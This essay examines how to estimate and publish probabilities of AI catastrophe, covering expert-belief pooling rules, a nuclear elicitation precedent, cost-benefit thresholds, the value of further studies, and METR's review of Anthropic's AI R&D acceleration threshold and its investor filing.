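Combining experts' judgments is no easier. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they are certainty of no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, for a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

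Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts often don't. For people who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. Lohn concedes that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be less accurate with triplets than with probabilities, which they have more practice using. Asking the two questions still seems worthwhile, since it takes little effort and shows whether an answer of "25%" is based on any evidence.

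### What numbers add, and the nuclear precedent

Murray and colleagues argue for using numerical risk estimates. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set limits on a model's capabilities, which are only a source of risk. A risk model could support a more useful claim, for instance that analysts are 90% confident the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if an AI model passes a certain benchmark score. A regulator could compare that figure with a legal limit or with the risks of another industry.

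Numbers also show where experts disagree. Two specialists who both call a risk "significant" may have estimates that differ a hundredfold. Separate estimates for each step show whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about the skill of the model. They can also show defenders which step most limits attackers. For people who find exact probabilities too precise, Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihood and harm into ten broad levels.

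In SaferAI's pilot study, Murray and colleagues point to a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants.

But nuclear panels had far more evidence to work with. Pumps, valves and backup generators fail often enough for operators to count the failures, and a plant keeps much the same design for decades. Engineers also know the physics and can run experiments on it. Analysts combine all this in diagrams of how an accident could unfold, then ask experts about the parts nobody has observed, such as whether the containment building would hold after the core melted.

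Suppose the equipment records imply one core melt per 10,000 years of operation, and experts' estimates of the chance that the containment then fails range from 1% to 50%. The rate of a major release is then between one in a million and one in 20,000 per year. The estimates differ by a factor of 50, but even an expert who was sure that the containment would fail couldn't put the rate above one in 10,000 per year.

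Crime records constrain some of the baseline figures in SaferAI's ransomware model, but an estimate of human extinction has no step based on counted events that could constrain the others. The nuclear precedent therefore supports using elicitation for cybercrime much more than it supports using it for the probability of extinction.

### When a range is enough

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units. On average, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 0.2%. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and has a chance *e* of preventing a loss *L* is worth taking on average when the probability of the loss is above *c*/(*eL*).

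A government that rejects the precaution is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%, even if no one has written down a number. Critics can reply that the government may have other reasons, such as fairness to the people who would pay. Fairness is a good reason to count the cost as more than 1 unit, but the government would still need some view of how likely the loss is.

If a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 1,000, and a panel's estimates of the chance of that loss run from 1% to 20%, the precaution saves between 10 and 200 units on average. Every panellist should therefore favour it. It would at least break even if all the estimates were ten times too high, so narrowing the range would be a waste of time for this decision. But if the government can afford only this precaution or a flood barrier that also costs 1 unit and prevents a 2% chance of losing 1,000, it can't tell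 which to choose, because the barrier saves 20 units on average and the precaution could save more or less than that.

A range of 0.001% to 5% doesn't settle even the first question, because the precaution saves 0.01 units at one end and 50 at the other. Suppose nine panellists answer 0.001% and a tenth answers 5%. The mean is 0.5%, five times the threshold, and the median is 0.001%, a hundredth of it. An analyst would therefore recommend the precaution based on the mean but advise against it based on the median.

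If the probability of the loss is either the worried panellist's 5% or 0.001%, the precaution is worth taking as long as the 5% has at least a 2% chance of being correct. Many people would find that chance easier to judge than the probability of the loss itself.

This reasoning can also justify too many precautions. If the loss were 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, even a probability of 0.001% would justify the precaution. A large enough loss would justify it at almost any probability, including one made up for a threat such as hostile aliens. For the most extreme losses, the arithmetic no longer separates good precautions from bad ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons is most persuasive.

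### When to buy better information

The government could pay for a study before deciding. The study is worth as much as it would improve the decision, so it is worth nothing if every possible result would lead to the same choice.

If the government treats each of the ten panellists as equally likely to be right, buying the precaution without a study saves about 5 units on average and costs 1, for a net gain of 4.0. A perfect study would show which estimate is correct. In the 10% of cases where the correct estimate is 5%, the government would buy the precaution and gain 49 units, and otherwise it would save its money. The average gain would be 4.9 units, so the study is worth about 0.9 units.

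No study of this kind can be worth more than the precaution costs, because the government can always just buy the precaution. Research is more valuable when the precaution is expensive. At a cost of 100 units, the threshold rises to 10%, which falls within the range of 1% to 20%, so the range no longer settles whether to buy the precaution.

| Cost of precaution | Threshold | Possible probabilities of a loss of 1,000 | Value of a perfect study |
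|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% or 20%, equally likely | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% (nine chances in ten) or 5% (one in ten) | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 1% or 20%, equally likely | 45 |

An imperfect study that pointed to the correct probability 80% of the time would be worth 26 units in the last row instead of 45, and less if the loss might happen before the results arrived. A study must also be able to change people's minds. A trial of how much AI helps hackers could do that for one part of a cybercrime estimate. On extinction, worried and sceptical forecasters were 20 points apart, and answering one of the best questions they could find would have narrowed that gap by about one point. A government deciding whether to take an expensive precaution therefore probably can't resolve that disagreement soon by funding research.

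### The EU's code and Anthropic's threshold

Murray and colleagues built their method for the four kinds of risk that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They can express these estimates as a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate", so a company can comply without producing a number that someone could later score.

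Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February 2026 assessment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models. The survey supported the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers, and Anthropic concluded from this that the risk was very low. METR didn't think the assessment adequately supported that conclusion.

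In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is for the company to make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more. The policy applies if Anthropic either observes or expects this.

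On November 10, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its planned share sale. According to Zinner, it states that Anthropic has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

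There is a good argument for acting on expectations here, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admits that it has previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards. The measurements were also too close to a factor of two to settle whether the company had crossed that threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The interval around METR's later estimate, which The Indian Express reports, also includes two.

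Whether "plausible" is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose tightening security too early does 1 unit of harm and tightening it too late does 9. If *p* is the probability that the company has crossed the threshold, the expected harm is 9*p* from waiting and 1 − *p* from acting. These are equal when *p* is 10%, so the company should act once *p* is higher than that, well before most of its researchers believe it has crossed the threshold.

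However, outsiders can't check this expectation. As Zinner points out, the filing gives no size or date for the acceleration and doesn't name the models expected to cause it. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from sharing forecasts of future models' scores. Even if such details could help competitors, Anthropic could give dated forecasts to an outside evaluator now and let the evaluator publish them with the results once they are too old to be useful to competitors.

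### What a published estimate should disclose

"Experts put the risk at 0.5%" would be an accurate but nearly useless summary of the ten-person panel above. Readers need to know the period covered, the safeguards the panel assumed and the exact event, including every alternative joined by "or". They also need to know whether a range describes one expert's uncertainty, the precision of the panel's average or the pooled uncertainty about the true value.

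Organisers should publish each person's anonymised answers from before and after the discussion. A reader who sees nine answers of 0.001% and one of 5% can apply a different pooling rule or threshold.

People who publish an estimate should report how many people they invited and how many answered, who funded the work, where the panellists work and what evidence they all received. If language models took part, readers also need the model versions and prompts. Risk modellers should mark which inputs are counts and which are a panel's judgments. Publishers should also report the results on seed questions, even when they are embarrassing.

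Companies have to keep some evidence secret, but they can still disclose that they left it out. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment of its research, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A company could publish the same kind of table with its own estimates.

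An estimate also needs an expiry date and a description of what would change it sooner. Old versions should stay available, with a reason for each change. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's decision on its newsroom or policy pages. The November 10 filing also dropped an earlier sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and a reader would have had to compare the versions to notice.
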